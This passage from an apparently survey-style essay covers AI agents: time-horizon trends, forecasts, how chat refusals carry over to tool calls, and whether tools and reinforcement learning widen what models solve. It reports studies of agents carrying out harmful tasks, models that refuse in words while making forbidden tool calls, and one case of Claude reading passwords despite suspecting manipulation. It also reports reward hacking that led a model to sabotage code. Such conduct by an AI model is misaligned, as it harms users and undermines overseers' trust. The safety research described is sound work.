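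Kwa and colleagues partly answer this objection. They fitted a trend only to models from 2023 onwards, using only HCAST and RE-Bench, and extended it backwards. The doubling time was 172 days, within the margin of error of the 207 days they got from all the data, so the early models fall roughly on the trend set by the later ones. But they also note a break in success rates between items of under a minute and tasks of over a minute, which the fitted curve does not capture. This is probably because the longer tasks require a model to work in a loop, which adds difficulty that task length doesn't measure. When METR enlarged its task set in 2026, it left out GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, partly because they would have needed significant changes to the harness. The curve from 2019 to 2022 therefore measures how well language models answer short questions, and it measures how well they act only from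 GPT-4 onwards.

### Sudden abilities and long tasks

The right-hand column of the table appears to jump from GPT-3.5, which completed 1 percent of the HCAST tasks, to GPT-4, which completed 23 percent. A year before GPT-4, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) had drawn attention to such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and concluded that nobody could predict these abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. Toolformer's gains from tools, which the smallest models mostly lacked, fit this description.

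The following year Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the suddenness comes from how researchers measure performance. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the argument, sharp jumps appear under measures such as exact match, which give no credit for nearly right answers. On the same tasks, the probability a model assigns to the correct tokens rises smoothly with the model's size.

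Agent tasks are an extreme case of all-or-nothing scoring. If a task has 20 steps, a model gets each step right independently with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the task, then the model succeeds with probability *p*²⁰. The model's time horizon, measured in steps, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, which is log 0.5 / log *p*.

| Success per step | Success on a 20-step task | Steps completed half the time |
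|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.3% | 2.4 |
| 80% | 1.2% | 3.1 |
| 85% | 3.9% | 4.3 |
| 90% | 12% | 6.6 |
| 95% | 36% | 13.5 |
| 99% | 82% | 69 |

The model's success rate on the 20-step task barely changes as its per-step reliability rises from 75 to 85 percent, then climbs rapidly, while its score on single steps rises evenly throughout. The last column resembles METR's curve. Once a model is fairly reliable, halving its error rate roughly doubles the length of task it can manage, so if the error rate falls at a steady percentage rate, the horizon grows exponentially.

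The same arithmetic roughly reproduces the jump between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If an HCAST task were equivalent to about 80 of the single-step tasks, success rates of 95 and 98 percent per step would give 2 and 20 percent for whole tasks, close to the actual rates of 1 and 23 percent. Part of this agreement is luck, since the November 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 97 percent on single steps, which would give 9 percent, but completed 30 percent of the tasks. Still, the example shows that fewer mistakes per step can produce a jump of this size without any new kind of ability.

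Unlike the agents in this model, real agents can notice and correct their mistakes. An agent that gets 90 percent of steps right and repairs half of its errors is as reliable as one that gets 95 percent right, and its success rate on the 20-step task triples. Kwa and colleagues saw this skill develop. They read 31 failed runs by the November version of GPT-4 and found that 12 had failed because the model kept repeating an action that didn't work. Of 32 failed runs by o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering, only two failed for this reason. The most common cause was now giving up too early, which accounted for 16 failures. No test of single steps would have revealed this change. It also came gradually, with the first clear improvement in GPT-4o, several months before o1.

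Some thresholds remain however a task is scored. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer, the type of network used in language models, can solve at a given level of difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. This result is a counterexample to the claim that emergence is always an illusion. However, it concerns one artificial problem, and nobody has shown that agent tasks have a similar threshold.

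*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, discusses whether an ability should still count as emergent if it appears suddenly under one measure but smoothly under a finer one. For agents, both descriptions are useful. A user who wants a program repaired gets little from a model that performs 18 of the 20 steps correctly, so in practice agents become useful quickly. A researcher who wants to know whether the model has begun to do something different will learn more from its results on the individual steps.

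### Predicting agent scores from other tests

If acting draws on the same abilities as answering questions, a model's scores on ordinary tests should predict its scores as an agent. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) examined this in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They collected the results of about 100 public models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding, and reduced them to a few underlying dimensions of ability. Agent performance followed a smooth S-shaped curve along these dimensions. A curve fitted to weaker models accurately predicted GPT-4's agent scores from its results on tests that involved no tools.

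This is good evidence for a difference of degree, at least for models up to GPT-4. But the researchers predicted GPT-4's scores when those scores already existed, an easier task than forecasting the scores of a model nobody has tested. The curve also relates one set of scores to another, so it can't be used to predict when a model will reach a given score.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) also forecast when agents would reach a given score. Its preferred method first projects how highly people will rate future models in head-to-head comparisons of their answers, then converts that rating into a score on an agent benchmark. In early 2025 the paper predicted that by the start of 2026 the best agents would solve 87 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in open-source software. Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 80.9 percent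 by late November 2025. The forecast was a little too high but close, even though its main input was people's ratings of conversational answers.

Such methods would have difficulty if developers started training specifically for agent tasks, since agent scores could then rise while other scores stayed the same. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the faster growth since 2024 may come from such training, in which reinforcement learning rewards models for completing tasks of many steps. They could not tell whether the gain would continue or was a one-time boost. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) writes that he had found it reasonably compelling that large increases in reinforcement learning might cause a leap, perhaps to a horizon of eight hours by August 2025. Instead, he saw no very large jumps that year. The doubling time did fall to about 135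 days, from 185 days in 2024 and around 210 historically, probably because of the new training.

### Tool AI and agent AI

The oldest forecasts were about what kind of AI would be developed, not how quickly. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised a research institute that worked on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as people at all kinds of tasks. He said it neglected the distinction between a tool and an agent. A tool in this sense is an AI that works something out, shows a person the result and leaves the decision to them, as a map program does when it suggests a route. An AI can be a tool in this sense whether or not it calls tools of its own. Karnofsky thought a tool-AGI was possible and that "it ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work".

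The writer Gwern Branwen replied in 2016 in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He argued that AIs that only do computation to support people would be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than AIs that act for themselves, "because all problems are reinforcement-learning problems". An AI that acts can, for instance, choose which information to gather next. Competition would therefore push developers from tools to agents, whatever they first intended.

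*Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, a 2023 forum discussion, compared the two forecasts eleven years after the first. One participant credited Karnofsky with more or less foreseeing the boom in generative AI, but thought Gwern's prediction was proving more accurate, because developers were turning generative models into agents as fast as they could. That judgement has held up. GPT-3 and the first version of ChatGPT were tools in Karnofsky's sense, and his default picture was accurate for a few years, but Stein found that by early 2026 most tool downloads were for tools that change something outside the model.

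Gwern was right about where developers would go and largely right about why, but they took a route less like the one he described. He had in mind agents that learned by reinforcement learning, whereas the agents developers built learned most of what they know by predicting text. The first systems added only a harness and some examples to that, and reinforcement learning on the outcomes of actions later improved them. His forecast therefore supports the view that acting is worth training for, but it doesn't settle how much of an agent's ability comes from that training.

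### The failures of 2023 and the forecasts since

AutoGPT, a free program released in March 2023, was the first popular attempt to turn GPT-4 into a general agent. It gave the model a goal, had it break the goal into smaller tasks, and called it repeatedly with its own notes as input. The attempt failed, with users soon reporting that the program got stuck in loops and ran up bills. AutoGPT already had most of what later agents have besides the model, including web search, file access and a form of memory, so the weak part was the model.

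Two benchmarks from 2023 measured how far agents lagged behind people. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) built working copies of a shop, a forum and other websites, and set tasks that users might want done there. The best agent based on GPT-4 completed 14 percent of the tasks, compared with 78 percent for people. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) asked questions that are simple for a person with a browser but require several steps. People answered 92 percent correctly, compared with 15 percent for GPT-4 with plugins.

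METR's later figures suggest that the agents of 2023 failed because their tasks were too long for the models to complete reliably. GPT-4 had a horizon of about three and a half minutes, and AutoGPT's users were giving it projects that would take a person hours. By the formula above, it had around a 2 percent chance of completing a five-hour task. At the end of 2023, an observer could reasonably have concluded that text predictors make poor agents and that something essential was missing, since the self-delusion argument offered an explanation for the repetition. Over the next two years, developers removed most of the obstacle by making models more reliable, while keeping the same basic loop.

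Once the time-horizon measure existed, anyone could extrapolate its trend, but the resulting forecasts were too low. Extending the 207-day doubling trend from o3's 110 minutes gives about five hours for February 2026, when METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about twelve. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, a figure she had already raised above the long-run trend. By early March she considered this much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it. She also doubted that the measure would mean much at that length. A month-long software project can usually be split into smaller pieces that different people do in parallel, so an agent that reliably handles two-week pieces might manage projects of almost any size.

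Cotra's new guess was far above the range she had given in January, when she put a 20 percent chance on less than about 15 hours and a 20 percent chance on more than about 40. Opus 4.6 had come two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and more than doubled Opus 4.5's horizon, though the uncertainty was so wide that she did not take the figure literally. She also pointed to agents that had written a browser and a C compiler, well-specified projects that would take a person weeks or months. Her forecast covered only software engineering. Expectations could also be too high. The eight-hour horizon that ryan_greenblatt had thought possible for August 2025 was more than twice what METR later measured for GPT-5, which was released that month.

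The pace may since have changed again. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on the company's internal data. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), it concludes that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the acceleration is probably due to AI doing part of the research. METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations remain very uncertain about how to interpret it. Kwa and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI would probably automate much of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, and that progress would then speed up.

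## 2024 to 2026: whether habits learned in conversation carry over to actions

As models become able to complete longer tasks, it matters more which tasks they accept. During post-training, developers teach models to refuse harmful requests, mostly with examples in which a user asks for text and the model declines. Whether these refusals carry over to tool calls is a good test of Conduct, the question of whether a model behaves differently when its output has effects. If a tool call is just more text, a model that declines to describe a harmful act should also decline to perform it.

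A model could fail this test because acting is a different kind of output, which training on conversations doesn't affect. It could also fail because it generalises poorly from conversations to unfamiliar inputs, as neural networks often do. Refusal rates alone can't show which explanation is right. Researchers can get better evidence by adding examples of tool use to the training and checking whether the gap closes.

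### Chatbots and browser agents in 2024

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) has 110 openly malicious tasks for agents, in categories such as fraud and harassment, expanded to 440 with vaguer versions and versions with hints. Each task requires two to eight simulated tools and has a harmless counterpart. For example, the counterpart to ordering a fake passport is reporting a lost passport to a consulate. Many leading models carried out a large number of the harmful tasks when simply asked.

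In *AgentAlign*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) later measured how often three commercial models refused these tasks. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 86.4 percent, GPT-4o-mini 18.2 percent and Gemini 2.0 Flash 9.1 percent. On an older test that asks only for harmful text, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini refused about 90 percent or more. The two tests contain different requests, which may explain some of the gap.

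*Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025) reports a closer comparison, made in 2024, that used 100 harmful tasks for a web browser and a chat version of each. GPT-4o attempted 12 percent of them as a chatbot and 74 percent as a browser agent. The other browser agents attempted between 10 percent (Llama 3.1) and 67 percent (GPT-4 Turbo). Llama 3.1 and Claude 3 Opus changed least between the two settings.

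Kumar and colleagues also tested which part of the browser set-up mattered. When they put a Wikipedia page of about 25,000 tokens before the chat requests, only Gemini 1.5 became more compliant. When they gave the models simple tools for sending an email or posting a message, the models were about as cautious as in chat. Gemini 1.5 aside, neither a long input nor the tool-call format was enough by itself to undo the refusals. Kumar and colleagues suspected that developers had included simple function calls in their safety training but not long browsing sessions.

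### The same request with and without tools

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave eight models with public weights requests from AgentHarm in their original wording. They used four conditions that moved from conversation to action. In the first, the researchers offered no tools and asked for an answer in prose. The second added instructions describing the model as an autonomous assistant with tools, though it had none. The third supplied the tools but still asked for prose, and the fourth told the model to use them. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model refused.

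| Model | Chat | Described as an agent | Tools visible, prose requested | Told to use the tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 97 | 99 | 79 | 54 |
| Qwen3 32B | 97 | 97 | 81 | 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94 | 96 | 55 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89 | 97 | 72 | 61 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 73 | 81 | 64 | 45 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 94 | 94 | 87 | 78 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95 | 92 | 86 | 67 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 100 | 98 | 89 | 79 |

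Describing the model as an agent made little difference. Refusals fell in all eight models once the tools were visible, and fell further when the models were told to act. A model's refusals in chat also predicted its actions poorly. The refusal rates of Qwen3 32B and Gemma 4 12B differed by only three points in chat, but when both were told to use the tools, Gemma refused more than twice as often as Qwen.

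The chat figures overstate how much judgement the models lost, though. In chat, the models also refused between 23 and 61 percent of the harmless counterparts, even without counting replies that only said the necessary tools were missing, so some of the caution that disappeared when tools were available had little to do with harm. The scoring also differed, since a program checked the tool calls and another language model judged the chat replies. Still, the drop for a model such as Llama 3.1 8B is probably too large for these problems to explain. Rodríguez and colleagues also found that the models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones internally when tools were present.

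Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, avoided one of these difficulties by counting only the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat. They wrote 2,304 prompts set in finance, healthcare, education and law, and tested five open models. When tools were available, Qwen3 14B made an unsafe call for 52 percent of the requests it had refused. The figures were 29 percent for Mistral 7B, 23 percent for Llama 3.1 70B, 13 percent for Gemma 3 27B and 10 percent for Command R 7B. Command R's figure is low mostly because it rarely used tools. It made a call for only 11 percent of all harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. The prompts also differed slightly between chat and tool use, because the versions with tools named particular tools.

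Adding a safety reminder to neutral instructions reduced the rate from 25 to 3 percent in Gemma and from 63 to 39 percent in Qwen, but barely reduced it in Mistral. This is some evidence against a difference in kind, because a sentence in the prompt should not change tool calls so much if whatever governs a model's prose has no effect on them.

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, gave two models identical prompts with and without a payment tool. The prompts requested money transfers under a rule that limited each payment to $1,000. Without the tool, Llama 3.1 70B never gave advice that broke the rules, and Mistral 7B did so in at most 18 percent of cases for any type of request. With the tool, Llama broke the rules or tried to in up to 85 percent of cases and Mistral in up to 76 percent, though Mistral's rate for requests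 presented as emergencies was 18 percent with or without the tool. These failures may reflect trouble applying a rule as much as willingness to do harm, because the requests were ordinary business requests and Llama failed on 63 percent of even the plainest ones.

### Refusing and acting in the same run

A model can also refuse in words and make the forbidden call in the same run. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six leading models of early 2026 for this, using simulated tools from regulated fields such as pharmaceuticals and law. Most of the requests used known techniques for getting past refusals. Under neutral instructions, GPT-5.2 both refused and made a forbidden call in 21 percent of runs, and the other five models did so in 2 to 8 percent. When the instructions encouraged tool use, 211 of GPT-5.2's 266 refusals came with a forbidden call. Instructions that stressed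 safety reduced such cases to about 5 percent of runs across the six models.

These figures are less striking because the tool calls come before the final reply. A model may look up records, find that they are confidential and then decline to pass them on. In a real company the lookup might itself be a violation, but that is a different failure from deciding to refuse and then acting anyway.

The models are also hard to compare because in some runs they called no tools at all. Under neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no forbidden call in 80 percent of runs, compared with 21 to 33 percent for the other five models, but it made no call of any kind in 74 percent of runs. Among runs in which a model used at least one tool, all six models avoided forbidden calls in only 11 to 24 percent.

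In one failure, Claude wrote in its reasoning that the request was an attempt at manipulation. It still tried to read four passwords and keys, reasoning that the tools' access controls would determine whether the user had permission. The harness blocked the attempt. This reasoning has no close parallel in conversation, because no other system checks permissions before a chatbot's answer reaches the user. A model that expects such a check may therefore behave differently as an agent even if it applies the same principles.

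### Words and choices without tools

Models' stated values and their choices are also inconsistent when both are expressed only in text. Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, asked 24 leading models how altruistic they were and then had them choose between two options. On average, the models described themselves as 77.5 percent altruistic but chose the altruistic option 65.6 percent of the time, and three quarters overestimated their altruism. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) compared six models' stated values with the actions they selected in various cultural and social settings, and found that the two often differed. Research on people has found a similar gap between values and actions.

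Cartagena and Teixeira summarise an earlier test that found models' words and deeds inconsistent in over 30 percent of cases. Training a model on one had little effect on the other, even though both were text. *Language-Action Decoupling* (2026) brings words and deeds even closer together by having a model produce both in a single output. The model plays a manager who writes a trader's review and sets that trader's capital, and a decision counts as contradictory if, for example, the model praises the trader but cuts the capital.

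These results weaken the case that tool calls are special. A model's answer to a question about values doesn't reliably predict its choice between two options, even though both are text. We should therefore expect some mismatch between refusing in chat and refusing to act, even if a tool call is just another kind of text. However, the gap in Andric's study is only 12 points, much smaller than the largest drops that tools produced.

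### Training on examples of action

To close the gap, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three small open models on 18,749 examples. The examples paired harmful tasks with refusals, and harmless tasks with records of an agent completing them. The table shows refusal rates on AgentHarm in percent.

| Model | Harmful tasks, before | Harmful tasks, after | Harmless tasks, before | Harmless tasks, after |
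|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0 | 79.5 | 0 | 2.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 21.6 | 85.8 | 0 | 5.7 |
| Functionary Small | 52.8 | 88.6 | 0.6 | 12.5 |

Telling the original models to refuse harmful requests had much less effect, raising Ministral's rate only to 0.6 percent and Qwen's to 44.3 percent.

A few examples of refusal can be enough to make a model avoid harm much more often when it acts. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) trained a model to operate a computer, using a mixture of ordinary tasks, tasks with risks to handle, and 81 trajectories in which the agent explicitly refused. The model avoided harm in 66.3 percent of cases on a safety test, compared with 13.0 percent when the 81 refusals were left out of the training data.

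Training on actions can also create the problem. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025), Hahm, Min and colleagues fine-tuned safety-trained models to carry out agent tasks. The models then refused harmful tasks less often and were more likely to complete them. A model trained on examples that almost always end in a completed task learns to complete tasks, including harmful ones.

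Anthropic found the same dependence on context in a study of reward hacking, published in November 2025. Reward hacking means earning a high score in training by cheating. A model that learned to do this on programming tasks also began to misbehave in other ways, such as trying to sabotage code. After safety training with ordinary chat prompts, the model behaved well on chat-like tests but still misbehaved on agentic tasks. Adding more varied situations to the safety training was one of the remedies that worked.

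Taken together, poor generalisation explains these results better than a difference in kind does. Zhang and colleagues taught refusal by fine-tuning on text, which would probably not have worked if such training couldn't affect actions. A weaker difference is still possible. Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that models choose tool calls and write prose through partly separate processes, and training on actions would help in that case too. Rodríguez and colleagues say that their experiments can't determine which stage of training produces the gap.

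The comparisons also provide little evidence about how models act when the consequences are real, because nearly all the tools were simulated. Only the text in the models' context indicated that they could act, and this text changed their behaviour. The tests therefore show that models respond to an apparent opportunity to act, but not that they treat a real payment differently from a simulated one that looks the same.

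### Limits of the remedy

Training a model to refuse harmful agentic tasks may make it less useful. Zhang and colleagues reported little loss of usefulness. Ministral's score on harmless tasks fell from 69.1 to 63.3 percent, while the other two models' scores rose. But *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on the same data and found that the model scored high on safety but its usefulness collapsed.

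Training may also fail to carry over from one agentic task to another. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, argue that acting safely is inherently harder to generalise than acting. Suppose a drone has to reach a point on the far side of a no-fly zone. Moving the destination one metre to the left barely changes the direct route, but it may change the safe route from one side of the zone to the other. If *f* gives the best behaviour for each task *V*, its Lipschitz constant measures the largest change in behaviour relative to a change in the task:

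$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)=\sup_{V_1\neq V_2}\frac{\|f(V_1)-f(V_2)\|}{\|V_1-V_2\|}$$

Slutzky and colleagues prove that, for a simple class of control problems and under certain conditions, this constant can be arbitrarily larger when the behaviour must also be safe. A larger constant generally makes a function harder to learn from examples. They also fine-tuned a Llama 3.2 model to imitate either a careful or a careless teacher on customer-management tasks. The model imitated both about equally well on tasks from its training, but on new tasks it imitated the careful teacher considerably less well than the careless one. This would explain why adding agentic examples helps on similar tasks without solving the problem in general, and the explanation doesn't depend on a difference in kind between text and action.

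Models released in 2026 still have the gap, at least those with public weights. Gemma 4, one of the newest models Rodríguez and colleagues tested, refused 16 to 27 percentage points less often when told to use tools than in chat, a smaller drop than in most of the older models. For leading commercial models, the most recent evidence is Cartagena and Teixeira's from February 2026, and several newer generations have come out since.

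## 2025 to 2026: whether tools, and training with them, widen what a model can solve

Reach, another of the five questions, is whether a system with tools solves problems that a text-only model fails however many attempts it gets. Developers who build an agent usually give the model tools and also train it to use them, and either change could widen the range of problems the system solves. If the tools are responsible, the network may be the same text predictor as before, whereas training may have taught it something that predicting text did not.

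Researchers use pass@k to distinguish how reliably a model solves problems from which problems it can solve at all. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a problem succeeds. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@k at a large k approximates the model's capability boundary, the set of problems it can solve at least once in very many attempts. If a change raises pass@1 but not pass@256, the model has become more reliable on problems it could already solve.

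### Guessing twenty bits

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, prove that a tool can widen the range of problems a model can solve. Their proof uses a random oracle, an imaginary function that always gives the same output for the same input, but whose output nobody can predict from the input. Real hash functions such as SHA-256, which turn any text into a fixed number of random-looking bits, approximate it. Suppose a problem requires the function's m-bit output for some input.

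1. The same network attempts the problem with and without a tool that computes the function.
2. With the tool, the network writes a call and the harness returns the m bits. Let p be the probability of the whole correct trajectory.
3. Without the tool, the network has to write the m bits itself. There are 2^m equally likely possibilities, and nothing in the input favours any of them, so it is right with probability 2^−m.
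4. The rest of the trajectory is equally probable in both cases, so the text-only probability is

$$P_{\text{text}}=2^{-m}\,p$$

For m = 20 and p = 0.5, this is 0.5 divided by 1,048,576, or about 5 in 10 million. A model that succeeds half the time with the tool would need about two million attempts on average to succeed once without it. In 256 attempts without the tool, its chance of succeeding at least once is about 1 in 8,000.

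Lin and Xu count a trajectory as within a model's range, which they call its empirical support, if the model produces it with probability at least ε. With ε at one in a million, the trajectory is within range with the tool and out of range without it. The proof needs a threshold because a language model gives every token some probability, so a text-only model could in principle guess the bits, although no feasible number of attempts would be enough for the 256 bits of SHA-256.

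The theorem compares a model plus a tool with the same model alone. The network is identical in both cases, so the ability to solve more problems belongs to the model and tool together and implies no change in the network.

Lin and Xu also argue that adding a tool removes no solutions, because a model can always answer without calling it. This shows that every text-only solution keeps some probability, but not that the probability stays above the threshold. A model that often calls the tool gives less probability to text-only solutions, so some could fall below the threshold in practice.

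### Long computations in short programs

Few real tasks involve guessing a hash, so Lin and Xu's other argument, about length, matters more in practice. A program that checks every number up to 10 million takes a few dozen tokens. A model doing the same checks in writing would need at least 10 million tokens, and the models in their experiments could write at most 16,384. For any token limit, some problems are large enough that the written checks exceed the limit while the program still fits.

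This result applies to particular methods, and a text-only model may still reach the same answer by a shorter one. To add up the whole numbers from 1 to 10 million, a program can loop through all of them, while a text-only model can use the formula n(n + 1)/2 and get 50,000,005,000,000 in one line. The limit on length therefore stops a text-only model only when no short method exists or the model can't find one.

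One of Lin and Xu's examples is a problem that seems to have no obvious shortcut. A polygon has m sides of length a and n sides of a different length b, and its corners lie on a circle of radius a + b. The task is to count the pairs (m, n), with both numbers at most 100, for which such a polygon exists. The model worked out the geometry itself to get an equation for each pair, then wrote a program that tested all 10,000 pairs and returned 940. Testing the pairs one by one in text would have taken far more tokens than the model had.

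Lin and Xu apply the same reasoning, less formally, to other tools. A search engine can return facts that a model would otherwise have to guess, and a file can store more than fits in the model's context. Many agent tasks depend on one or the other.

They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, by reinforcement learning on 10,000 mathematics problems with access to a Python interpreter, then compared it with the original Qwen3-8B working only in text. They tested both on problems from AIME, an American competition for school students, and on 512 of the hardest problems in Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level collection. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

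| Problems | Text, 1 attempt | Python, 1 attempt | Text, 256 attempts | Python, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3 | 78.3 | 90.0 | 96.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 51.8 | 68.4 | 86.7 | 96.7 |
| Omni-MATH | 35.9 | 51.3 | 68.4 | 82.0 |

A year's AIME has only 30 problems, so the gaps at 256 attempts come from two or three problems. The Omni-MATH result is more convincing. Of the 512 problems, the model with Python solved 79 (15.4 percent) that the text-only model never solved, and failed 1.8 percent that the text-only model did solve. Python also helped on problems that seem poorly suited to computation. On the problems whose solutions Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rated as least dependent on standard algorithms, the gap at 256 attempts was still about 9 points. There the model sometimes used code to test a conjecture numerically before looking for a proof.

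However, only the model with Python had received the extra reinforcement learning, so the comparison mixes the effect of the tool with the effect of training. Giving Python to the original model too would have separated the two effects.

### Tool calls that change little

A system can have a useful tool and gain little from it. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent asked what material a glove in a photograph is made of. The agent writes and runs Python code before answering, but the code only displays the photograph again. A model without tools answers correctly on the first try.

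Thyme and DeepEyesV2 are agents that write code to crop or enlarge images and to do calculations. One study compared each agent with two alternatives on 15 tests involving photographs, printed text, charts and visual mathematics. The alternatives were the same agent with a prompt that forbade code, and a separate model trained on data from DeepEyesV2's training pool, with the tool calls rewritten as ordinary reasoning. Of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools available, 93.2 percent were also solved by at least one alternative. For Thyme, the figure was 96.0 percent.

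Thyme's figure is weak evidence about the value of tools, because Guo and colleagues count every problem the agent solved while tools were available, whether or not it used one. Thyme solved about 16,900 problems but called a tool on only 804 of all those it attempted. DeepEyesV2's results are more informative because it called tools on about 28,000 problems. The table compares its answers on these problems with its answers when code was forbidden.

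| Outcome | Share of problems |
|---|---|
| Right both with and without tools | 52.3% |
| Wrong both with and without tools | 29.0% |
| Right only with tools | 9.3% |
| Right only without tools | 9.4% |

The tools therefore produced no net gain on these problems. Some of the changes in either direction are probably due to chance, since an agent can answer the same problem differently on a second attempt.

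The 93.2 percent makes the tools look slightly less useful than they were, because it counts a problem as solvable without tools if either of two alternatives solved it. Going by the results for the individual tests, DeepEyesV2 without code missed about 15 percent of the problems it solved with tools. The share of those problems that neither alternative solved varied greatly between tests. It was 25.7 percent on MathVision, a set of difficult visual mathematics problems, and 0.7 percent on a test of reading text in images.

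To find out which part of a tool call mattered, Guo and colleagues edited the agents' trajectories, keeping either the code without its result or the result without the code, and had the agents answer again. On charts, DeepEyesV2 with only the code was right or wrong on the same problems as the full agent 90.8 percent of the time, compared with 85.8 percent with only the result and 83.3 percent with no tools. Thyme's answers stayed slightly closer to the full agent's with only the result than with only the code. Guo and colleagues conclude that the agents learned how to call tools more reliably than they learned when a tool's output can change the answer.

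Writing a program can help a model work through a problem even if nobody runs it, but in some tests the returned results also mattered. On MathVerse, another set of visual mathematics problems, DeepEyesV2 scored 52.2 percent with complete tool calls, 48.0 percent with the code but not the results, and 48.6 percent with no tools.

These findings don't contradict Lin and Xu's theorem, which is about results a model can't obtain without the tool. In most of Guo and colleagues' tests, the model already had the image as input, so cropping it could make a detail clearer but couldn't add information from outside it. In Wang and colleagues' terms, these tools mostly facilitate the task.

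*MathConstraint* (2026) gave models the same 329 automatically generated combinatorial puzzles with and without Python, and got a very different result. With Python, GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 66.9 to 80.9 percent, Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 51.7 to 72.9 percent, and Claude 4.6 Sonnet's from 18.5 to 70.5 percent. Claude had the most to gain because it reasoned less in text and often settled on invalid solutions. These are overall accuracies, so they don't show how many puzzles the models could have solved in text with more attempts. They do show that Guo and colleagues' result depends on the kind of problem.

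Training can also make unnecessary tool calls more common. Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026) followed Qwen3-4B as it learned to answer questions with a search engine (*Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement*). On questions it had answered correctly early in training with two searches or fewer, it later made more searches. Misleading search results sometimes turned a right answer into a wrong one.

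In their remedy, the model tries each question with and without search during training. If it succeeds both ways, it also trains on a correct answer that used no search. If it succeeds only with search, it trains on the successful attempt with the fewest calls. This cut tool calls by 18 percent and raised accuracy by an average of 1.85 points.

### Reinforcement learning and a model's existing range

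Most of the training runs in these studies use GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model makes a group of attempts at the same problem. A program gives each attempt a reward, and the training compares that reward with the group's average:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes the tokens of an attempt more probable if A is positive and less probable if it is negative. If one attempt in eight succeeds, with rewards of 1 and 0, A is about 2.6 for the success and −0.38 for each failure. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so A is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. In the tool-calling runs in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026), only about 20 percent of the prompts gave the model any difference in reward to learn from.

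GRPO can therefore reinforce only what the model already does some of the time. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight attempts contains a success less than 1 percent of the time. Some researchers conclude that reinforcement learning only makes a model's existing good solutions more frequent, without adding new ones.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, provide the best-known evidence for this. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the original models caught up and overtook them. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. In another run, the share of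 training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30 percent of the time and another 2 percent of the time. Training raises the first rate to 90 percent but lowers the second to zero, so average accuracy rises from 16 to 45 percent. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only one.

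Yue and colleagues also checked whether the base models were getting correct answers by guessing. They read a base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems. The results were similar for programming, where a correct answer is even harder to reach by luck because the program has to pass a set of tests.

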